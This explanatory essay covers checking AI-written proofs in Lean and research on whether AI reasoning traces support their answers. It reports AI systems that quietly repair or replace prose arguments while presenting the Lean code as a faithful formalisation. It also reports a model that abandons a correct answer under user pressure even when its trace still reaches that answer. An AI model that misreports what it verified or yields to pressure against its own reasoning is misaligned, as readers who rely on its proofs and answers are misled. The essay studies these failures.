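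### The order of the checks

Someone who receives an AI-written proof with a formalisation can check it as follows:

1. **Fix the formal statement.** A person writes the theorem in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and keeps it in a file that the AI system cannot change. This should happen before the search for a proof begins, because a system that writes its own statement may settle on one that is easier to prove.
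2. **Read it.** Experts in the subject read the statement and every definition it depends on, including those it takes from Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics in Lean.
3. **Compile the proof.** If any step fails, Lean reports an error.
4. **List the axioms.** Anything beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation.
5. **Recheck it independently.** A separate checker confirms the proof, and confirms that it proves the statement from step 1. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a familiar-looking theorem in the AI's file may not have its usual meaning.
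6. **Compare the formal proof with the prose.** This matters if anyone intends to learn from the prose or rely on its intermediate results.

Computers can do the compiling, listing and rechecking, and anyone can repeat those steps. The recent disputes have been over the reading and comparing, which require experts.

The mechanical steps went well in a release from the summer of 2026. At the start of August, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) responded to a new batch of proofs from OpenAI, including one on a problem Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* covers a release of ten results, apparently the same batch. The ten main files contained no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program instead of having the kernel check each step. Elsewhere in the release,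 `sorry` appeared only in files that set up the theorems as challenges so that a tool called Comparator could recheck the proofs. noze points out that a person still has to judge whether each formal statement is the conjecture named in the title, because a mistake there produces a theorem that is "true and off target" without causing an error message.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of such a mistake. A textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n*, it has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*. There is therefore no smallest *n* without a solution, so *r* does not exist.

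A natural-looking Lean translation still compiles. It finds the smallest element of a set with the function `sInf`, which has to return a number for every set and returns 0 for the empty one. The code therefore sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean correctly confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. The formal theorem is true, but it is about the number 1, whereas the textbook's definition gives *r* no value. Mathlib contains many such default values. For example, dividing 1 by 0 gives 0. Experienced Lean users know to look for them, but an expert in the mathematics who is new to Lean may not.

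Meta had problems of this kind on a large scale. In the spring of 2026 it announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results the system had proved in the algebraic geometry book, about 60% of the book, appeared to be exactly those already in Mathlib.

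These comments come from an online discussion about individual books, not a systematic count across all 26, but they show that compiling is weak evidence that a translation is faithful. As a check on a proof, compiling has a false acceptance rate close to zero, but a mistranslated theorem compiles as easily as a faithful one if it is provable. Meta's project also checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, but those checks evidently missed errors that experts quickly found.

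Writing a correct formal statement can be hard for people too. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* labels its versions of two of the problems, the Hodge conjecture and Yang–Mills, as incomplete and not valid targets for a proof.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues use the textbook example to prove a limit on what any automatic translator can do. To avoid producing a theorem about a nonexistent *r*, a translator has to determine whether *n* exists. This is easy for *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n*, but the textbook could have used any polynomial equation.

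The proof uses a classic result, completed in 1970, that for any program there is a polynomial equation that has a solution in natural numbers exactly when the program halts on input *n*. Nine unknowns are enough. The textbook's *n* is then the smallest input on which the program runs forever, so it exists only if the program runs forever on some input.

Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Deciding whether *n* exists is even harder. Suppose someone had a device that could answer any single halting question. They could ask about input 0, then 1, then 2, and stop if the device reported an input on which the program runs forever. But if the program halts on every input, they would never finish asking. The proof shows that no other way of using the device would settle the question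 either. With more complicated definitions of *n*, Bastounis and colleagues obtain questions at every higher level of a standard scale of difficulty. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of that scale.

The practical consequences are much smaller than this suggests, because the theorem is a worst-case result about an infinite family of definitions. The halting problem is unsolvable in the same sense, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs halt. Textbook authors normally show that the objects they define exist, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a real text contains a definition for which this can't be done.

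The theorem also applies only to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or declare that none is possible, not to one that may report "I could not establish that *n* exists." A translator can also avoid the problem by writing the assumption into the formal theorem: *if* such an *n* exists, then the identity holds for *r*. It is debatable whether this is strictly faithful, since the textbook took the existence of *n* for granted, but an expert reading the statement would see exactly what it assumes.

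So the theorem rules out a perfect translator that never leaves a question open, but it does not show that current systems must often mistranslate ordinary mathematics. The errors in Meta's textbooks are better evidence that they do, and improved systems could make fewer of them.

### A false proof that became a true one

Even if the formal statement is exactly right, the formal proof can differ from the prose proof. To show this, Bastounis and colleagues wrote an incorrect prose proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. According to their prose, −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root, so the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is non-negative because both factors are. Both steps are wrong, because the double root is 1, not −1, and *x* − 1 is negative when *x* is below 1.

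GPT-6 Astra Ultra, a version of OpenAI's flagship model, was given an invalid prose proof of a true theorem and asked to write it as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct multiplicities of the roots and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A reader who saw only the prose and was told that Lean had verified its "translation" would wrongly conclude that the prose proof was valid. The prose reaches a true conclusion by invalid reasoning, much like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

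In another test, the prose proved a fact about symmetric matrices by first changing to a more convenient basis. The model's Lean proof used a different argument that didn't change the basis. Both proofs are sound, but Lean had checked only the second.

These substitutions follow from how such systems work. The system writes Lean code using the prose as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it as a proof of the fixed statement. Lean never compares the code with the prose. If the prose is wrong, a system that followed it strictly would never succeed, so the procedure favours systems that repair or replace the argument without reporting the change. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to check the translation and compare it with the original prose.

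### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers and weather forecasters use them routinely. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that the speed can grow without bound. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI published the Lean code and a 166-page paper.

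The official problem comes in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two in which the flow breaks down. In its solution, an outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the prize version allows a force if it is smooth. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the prize's terms, and treated OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million as a sign of doubt. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that he was thrilled it had been solved.

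Experts must check that a formal statement includes conditions such as "smooth". Without that word, someone could make the flow break down simply by applying an infinite force. A Lean theorem that left out this condition would be nearly worthless, but its proof would still compile.

Mathematicians found the paper very hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems, called it terribly written. But because the Lean code had compiled, few of their colleagues thought the result was wrong.

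In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, about an operation that undoes a certain kind of differentiation. It turns a function *F* into another function, written *N*⁻¹*F*, and the lemma limits how large *N*⁻¹*F* and its derivatives can become. Write ‖*F*‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The two versions of the bound are:

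| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅ |

*C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. The paper's bound uses four more derivatives of *F* than it controls in the result, and the Lean code's bound uses five. The Lean bound is weaker because the extra derivative may be very large. If *F* is a wave that oscillates 100 times over a unit of length, each derivative is 2π × 100, or about 628, times larger than the one before.

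The difference comes from the method. Both proofs break *F* into waves and add up their contributions. In the paper's argument, the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* shrinks like 1/*k*³, while the Lean code uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which requires one more derivative. The faster decay isn't necessary. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so the paper's total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks correct, though the evidence for it is this short argument rather than the Lean theorem.

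Another, more substantial mismatch occurs in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper bounds a quantity using only a measure of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it cannot simply be converted into the paper's bound. The Lean proof splits the expression differently and uses other inequalities. Its result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's bound holds only at almost every moment.

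Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. They examined only a few passages, so their findings do not show how common such mismatches are in the whole paper. They expect to find more, and think substantial ones are very likely in a companion proof about fluids without viscosity, which they had given only a preliminary examination. They described checking by hand as "delicate and highly time consuming", but when they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about the passages, it pointed out both discrepancies above within about three minutes.

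Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. It also reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible and consistent with what happened in the small examples. But if there are two proofs, Lean has verified only the one that isn't in the paper. OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That may be true of the main theorem, but not of Lemma 8.6 as printed.

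This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, because the formal statement and the Lean proof are enough. It does matter to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because they would have to check the paper's argument themselves or use the weaker bound. It also matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper why the flow breaks down, since the proof could pass the Lean check even if the paper's explanation contains an error.

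### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle can sweep out as it turns. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start working out what the results mean. The third was the existence of Yang–Mills theory, for which OpenAI at first released neither the paper nor the code.

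The formalisation was a much larger job than for Navier–Stokes. According to OpenAI's dates, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on Peter Woit's blog, the model produced the prose proof on 9 September and the Lean version was complete 37 days later, on 16 October. OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form a group to assess the result. He brought in Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) in Троицкий вариант — Наука. Jaffe was a founder of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the prize problems.

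The committee concentrated on whether the formal statement matched the problem, where its expertise was most useful. A physicist can't improve on the kernel's check of a million lines, but the kernel can't check whether the definitions match what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. The formal result did not depend on the prose proof, so the committee could compare the formal statement with the problem without following all of the prose. That also means its approval of the formal result doesn't justify trusting the 1,147 pages of prose. According to Mint, the committee published the Lean code with its verdict but not the manuscript. It released the manuscript later, after criticism for withholding it.

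Woit's objection concerns the kind of existence that OpenAI proved. To construct a theory like this, mathematicians usually start with approximations on a grid inside a finite box, then make the grid finer and the box larger. They want to show that the approximations converge to one definite theory. A *compactness* argument shows only that some selection from the approximations has a limit, without identifying the limit or ruling out others. For example, taking every other term of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on gives a selection that converges to 0 or to 1, depending on where one starts.

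The official problem description excludes this weak kind of existence unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as the standard axioms for these theories and the *mass gap*, meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Woit argues that OpenAI has established nothing comparable to a mass gap. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* gives this some support, reporting that the accompanying paper itself proves neither the mass gap nor that the limit of ever larger boxes is unique.

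The best available answer relies on the exception, under which the exclusion does not apply if the formal theorems establish enough properties of the limit. Jaffe's approval matters because he helped write the rule, but he was assessing the result at OpenAI's invitation, and his approval does not show which properties count as enough. In Mint's report, Witten, who wrote the rule with Jaffe and is not a member of the committee, called the proof a "very important milestone". This shows that he takes the result seriously, but not that he thinks it meets the existence part of the prize problem. He expects a proof of the mass gap to be "pretty far off". On the evidence so far, OpenAI has a machine-checked theorem about Yang–Mills theory that leading physicists consider important, but its claim to have solved the existence part of the prize problem is unsettled.

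OpenAI's broader claims are weaker. Its October announcement also mentioned quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and a "unified completion of the Standard Model". The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles. The manuscript includes material on both topics, but Woit describes the committee's assessments of that material as highly incomplete. He also objects that the proposed completion has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. If he is right, even a flawless Lean proof about the proposed theory would not establish the completion OpenAI announced.

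## Why a plausible reasoning trace does not show that the answer is correct

Most AI answers come with a trace in ordinary prose, if they include any reasoning, and few come with a Lean proof. A reader who finds no error in the trace will usually conclude that the answer is correct. That conclusion depends on five premises, and any of them can be false even when the trace reads well.

Suppose museum tickets cost $12 each, or $9 each for anyone who buys ten or more, and a user asks for the least that a party of eight can pay. The answer is $90. Eight tickets at full price cost $96, nine cost $108, ten at the lower price cost $90, and any larger number costs more than that. Here is how a trace could break each premise:

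| Premise | Trace that breaks it | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are complete | Eight tickets are too few for the lower price. At full price they cost 8 × $12 = $96. | $96 |
| Each step follows | Ten tickets are cheaper each, so they must be cheaper in total. They cost 10 × $9 = $90. | $90 |
| Each step uses the facts of this problem | Parties of eight or more pay $9 each, and 8 × $9 = $72. | $72 |
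| The steps lead to the stated answer | Eight tickets cost $96 and ten cost $90, so the least is $90. | $96 |
| The answer addresses the question | Tickets cost $12 or $9, and $9 is the lower price. | $9 |

The incomplete trace contains only true statements, but it leaves out the option of buying two spare tickets. The trace with the bad inference reaches the right answer by luck, since the same argument would give a price of $90 for a party of seven, when seven full-price tickets cost $84. The multiplication is correct in the trace that ends in $72, and a reader can find the error only by going back to the problem.

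A reader can establish that the answer is $90 by confirming all five premises, which means comparing the prices with the museum's list, redoing the sums and looking for a cheaper option. The trace is useful because it shows the reader what to check. A reader who finds the trace convincing but doesn't check the premises is still assuming that they are true.

Gaps are common in practice. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) classified the faults in 112 wrong solutions to research-level mathematics problems. It found incorrect reasoning in 77 and "unjustified compression", meaning skipped or condensed steps, in 80, so at least 45 had both. These counts cover only wrong solutions, so they do not show how often correct ones have gaps.

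People also leave gaps in their reasoning. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) translated 386 human-written derivations into formal logic and tested whether each step follows from the premises it cites. Only 202, or 52.3%, passed. But of the 230 claims that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 did follow from the full set of premises in the problem. Failing a strict check is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, and some failures may come from the translation.

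When a reasoning trace leaves out the justification for a step, anyone who wants to confirm the answer has to supply it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training a model for olympiad mathematics, instructs the grader to accept a step justified only by "clearly" if a reader could routinely reproduce it from what is already written. It also instructs the grader not to treat a true conclusion as validating a flawed derivation.

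### A program that checks every step

Programs can't check most prose traces, so it is hard to measure how often the premises fail. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using iGSM, a collection of synthetic arithmetic word problems in a grade-school style. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which others, so a second program can check every step of a trace against the problem.

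One of their examples concerns manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine, and the generator does not care about anatomy). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does each salt marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The correct trace has five steps:

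1. Ilea per manatee: *w* = 18
2. Manatees per marsh: *A* = 3 + *w* = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: *Q* = *A* = 21
4. Organs per manatee: *m* = *Q* + *w* = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per marsh: *z* = *A* × *m* = 21 × 16 = 14

The walruses are irrelevant. Suppose the step for organs per manatee were *m* = *A* + *w*. It would add the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense. But *A* and *Q* are both 21, so the step would still give 16 and the answer would still be 14. Every symbol would be defined and every sum would be correct. If the problem had given each manatee 4 salivary glands instead of 21, the correct answer would be 2, but the faulty step would still lead to 14.

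The checking program rejects the faulty version. It tests whether a trace defines each symbol before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch. It saw only valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, including lengths it had never met in training:

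| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Of those, traces that pass every syntactic and arithmetic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 (95.0%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 (78.1%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 (51.2%) |

On problems within its training range, this model's correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. But on problems with 23 operations, almost a third of its correct answers came with invalid traces, and in about half of those, a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

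Most of the wrong steps were harmless by coincidence. At 23 operations, 377 traces with right answers were faulty because a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the step still gave the right value, as in the manatee example. In 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the wrong value was used to calculate the answer but didn't change it. One of these traces used 15 for a quantity *x* that should have been 6, but the answer was 9 times the difference between *x* + 5 and *x*, which is the same for any *x*. In the other 4, no later step used the wrong value.

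Such coincidences are probably much rarer in ordinary arithmetic, because arithmetic modulo 23 has only 23 possible values, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. The checker is also strict. It rejected one trace for containing a capital *U* where the model had defined a lowercase *u*. The 31.6% figure therefore should not be assumed to hold for other systems. It was fairly stable across three training runs, at 29% to 32%. But Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, had reported a right answer with a valid trace for 76.8% of problems at 23 operations, against 39.7% here, so a better-trained model may show a smaller gap. The more general warning is that the gap grew on problems longer than those in training.

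In the same data, checking the steps separated right answers from wrong ones well. At 23 operations, the model answered 58% of the problems correctly. Of the 1,735 traces that passed the checker, 1,626 (94%) had the right answer, compared with 32% of the 2,361 that failed. Every answer came with a trace, so the presence of a trace could not show which answers were right.

The figure is 94% and not 100% because the checker checks which quantities a step uses, but not how the step combines them. In one problem, an enclosure holds 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with 0 each and 1 lizard with 8, for a total of 20 bones. The model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the number of lizards by the crocodiles' bones, which gave 12 + 56 + 0 = 68, or 22 modulo 23. The trace passed despite the wrong answer because it used the right six numbers and its arithmetic was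 correct. At 20 operations, 124 of the 132 wrong answers that passed had this kind of error.

A trace that contains only relevant steps can look carefully planned, and Ye and colleagues had treated short solutions as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, whether or not it is needed. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. They also gave the original model familiar kinds of problem but asked for a different quantity. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps were for the question the problem would normally have asked. The original model's traces had so few unnecessary steps largely because of its training examples and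 how the questions were posed.

### Training on corrupted traces

A model might occasionally produce invalid traces but otherwise depend on valid ones. To test how much validity matters, Puduppully and colleagues trained additional models on deliberately corrupted traces.

For one model they swapped the traces, so that each problem came with the right answer and a trace from an unrelated problem. For others they shuffled the words and numbers in the opening sentences into one unreadable block and left the remaining sentences intact. Another model learned to give the answer with no trace. None of the models trained on swapped or shuffled traces ever produced a trace that passed the checker. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

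| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The model with swapped traces correctly answered 82% of the problems within its training range, each time after writing about something else. When asked about the bones of a shark, for example, it wrote three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. The model with no trace scored 88% on the same range, so the swapped traces did not help and may have done a little harm. Both models did well because most of the problems in that range are short enough to answer without a trace. On problems with 20 operations,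 both scored close to the 15% that a program would get by always answering 0.

Training on shuffled traces did improve accuracy. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained with 30% of the sentences shuffled answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% for the model with no trace. At 20 operations, the figures were 44% and 18%. With 10% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy matched that of the model trained on valid traces.

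This is possible because a model can use its trace to store results. A language model does a fixed amount of computation in each pass, as Nwadike and colleagues explain, so it cannot work through an arbitrarily long calculation in one pass. If it writes an intermediate result into the text, later passes can use it. The shuffled block still contained the numbers. In one trace the block was gibberish, but two of the readable steps after it used the correct values 13 and 22 from it, and the trace ended in the right answer. Such a trace is of little use to a reader who wants to confirm the argument, even though it helps the model reach the answer.

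Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the co-authors, had already obtained related results with mazes in a study by Valmeekam and others. A valid trace in that study records the run of a standard search algorithm, so a program can check it. According to Puduppully and colleagues, models found correct routes while writing invalid traces, and training on completely unrelated traces kept much of the benefit of training on valid ones. Models trained on swapped traces sometimes did best on unfamiliar types of maze, in sharp contrast to the collapse on long arithmetic problems. One possible explanation they offer is that the unfamiliar mazes had a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer arithmetic problem needs more steps in sequence, so the content of the trace matters more.

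Kambhampati's group drew a broad conclusion in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Kambhampati compares traces to the words people mumble to jog their memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. The results with mazes and swapped traces fit this comparison, but those on long arithmetic problems fit it less well, because there the model with unrelated traces did no better than the model with none.

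Puduppully and colleagues make a narrower claim, about what a reader may conclude from the text of a trace. An invalid trace does not justify the answer, whatever happened inside the model. Their models are small and their problems synthetic, and they call direct extrapolation to the most capable systems unwarranted. They also did not measure faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may have reasoned usefully internally even if its trace is invalid, and their experiments cannot show what produced any particular answer. Finding that out would take other methods, including tests for influences on the answer that the trace leaves out.

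### Traces that reach one answer and outputs that give another

A reasoning trace may be sound and the answer still wrong, because the model writes its answer separately. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied this in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looking at what happens when users push back. They asked models a question, then challenged the answer eight times in a row by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer, without ever offering new evidence.

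In one multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is found, the correct option was C, between two folds at the back of the mouth. When asked "Are you sure?", the model Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but then gave D in its output.

Li and colleagues examined the first time Qwen3-32B changed a right answer to a wrong one. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the trace still reached the right answer in 50.7% of 67 such changes, so it did not match the answer the model gave. On a harder set, the same was true of 50.0% of 40 changes. A language model identified each trace's conclusion, and when a different model repeated this for 100 of the mismatches, it agreed on 86, reached no verdict on 13 and disagreed on one. The evidence for other models is thin. GPT-OSS-20B also showed many mismatches, but from only 14 and 17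 changed answers. On grade-school arithmetic the share was lower, 32% of 25 changes, probably because the last line of the calculation is the answer.

These figures describe answers that changed under pressure and do not measure how often an ordinary answer contradicts its trace. Traces also seem to have made the model less likely to change its answer under pressure. It did so on 30% of the general-knowledge questions with the trace off and 12% with the trace on.

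A user who can see the trace can easily compare its conclusion with the answer and should treat a mismatch as a warning, but a mismatch does not show which of the two is right. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to agree with the trace, this did more harm than good. On the general-knowledge questions, it corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and turned 56% from right to wrong. After several rounds of pressure, the trace contained both the user's wrong suggestion and the right answer, and the model often gave the suggestion in its rewritten answer.

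The reverse failure, in which the intermediate steps are good but the answer is wrong, also occurs without any pressure. Puduppully and colleagues cite a question-answering study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati in which correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems.

### What experts find in whole solutions

The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that findings on smaller open models may not always apply to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that one well-known set of negative results, from Apple, came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. Two recent studies therefore had experts examine full solutions by much stronger models.

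The newer one is by Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026). For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, they took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve each one in numbered steps. For each of the 237 solutions they recorded separately whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim:

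| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

A grader who checked only the final answers would pass 154 solutions, but 24 of these (16%) contained a false step. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, those 24 (22%) still had the right answer. All 130 solutions without a false step had the right answer, as expected, since a wrong answer to a well-posed question has to involve a false claim somewhere.

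The 16% probably overstates how often a right answer lacked support. Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false claim in a solution even if the model made it while exploring an approach it later dropped, so most of the 24 answers may still rest on a sound argument. But they did not count an omitted proof as a false claim, so some of the 130 clean solutions may be incomplete.

The labels were also hard to produce. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions. Separately, two language models annotated every solution by debating each other. In the cases both procedures covered, they agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, including the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions that matter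 most here.

Grading final answers can also go wrong, because the answer key may contain errors. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved one of these questions correctly would have been marked wrong.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhDs whether 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry used the kind of reasoning the problems were meant to test. The specialists judged that 35.2% of the solutions took a shortcut at an essential step, such as guessing a general rule from a few cases, quoting from memory a formula that the solution should have derived, or dropping a condition to solve an easier problem. In one solution, the model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed" and then tried a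 candidate.

Ren and colleagues had used an automatic judge to make sure that the sample contained enough suspicious solutions, so the 35.2% does not estimate how common shortcuts are. For estimates, they relied on an automatic judge, which found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% for olympiad problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. The rate rises sharply with difficulty, but these estimates are rough. On the 300 expert-labelled solutions, their final judge missed 39% of the shortcuts, and its reported rates imply that the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged.

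Some shortcuts give no reason to doubt the answer. In one problem, a model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers in that region and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the answer is proved once a program has confirmed that the six numbers are prime and that their product is right, just as multiplication confirms Cole's factors. The method matters to a teacher, but a user who only needs the primes can ignore it.

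A solution that guesses a pattern from three cases does not show that its answer is correct, because the fourth case could be different. The test for a user is whether the steps rule out every other answer, regardless of how elegant the method is.

Users who ask for proper derivations may also get fewer right answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues instructed a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. It abstained on 27.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. Most of the correct answers it lost had relied on what the judge considered a shortcut. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

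### Why good traces on average do not certify one answer

Traces do raise accuracy. In the arithmetic experiments, at 20 operations, the model trained on valid traces answered 83% of the problems correctly, and the model with no trace answered 18%. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is often critical of claims about AI reasoning, but her first point about traces to Quanta Magazine was "It works." If a system writes a trace before it answers, that is a reason to expect more of its answers to be right. But this is a fact about the system's average accuracy, and users benefit from it even if they never read the trace.

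The structure of a trace also gives some information about accuracy. Kim and Yang (2026) trained a classifier to label each sentence of a trace by its role in an argument, such as claim, evidence or hedge. Their scoring method, *TRACE*, uses a formula to turn these labels into a score between 0 and 1. Moving from evidence to a claim raises the score, and consecutive hesitations lower it. They scored about 26,300 traces by seven models on 39 benchmarks. Across the 273 model-benchmark pairs, the average score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Trace length had a correlation of only −0.15 with accuracy.

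The score also helped in training. A small model reached 77.9% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems when it was rewarded for accuracy and length, and 84.7% when the reward also included the score. So the relationship is probably not just an accident of the benchmarks chosen.

However, each of the 273 points is an average over as many as 100 answers, and the scores of individual right and wrong answers lie much closer together. Depending on the subject, right answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average than wrong ones. How much this gap helps in judging a single answer depends on how widely the scores vary. As an illustration, suppose right answers average 0.62 and wrong ones 0.56, with scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. About 65% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones would then score above 0.59.

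By the formula for accepted outputs, an answer that scores above that threshold has about an 81% chance of being right if 70% of the system's answers are right, but only about a 32% chance on harder questions where 20% are. A high score raises the chance of being right in both cases, but most of the high-scoring answers to the hard questions are still wrong. Average scores vary much less than individual scores because most of the individual variation cancels out. The standard deviation of an average over 100 answers is about 0.008, so a small difference between two systems or two benchmarks can show up clearly.

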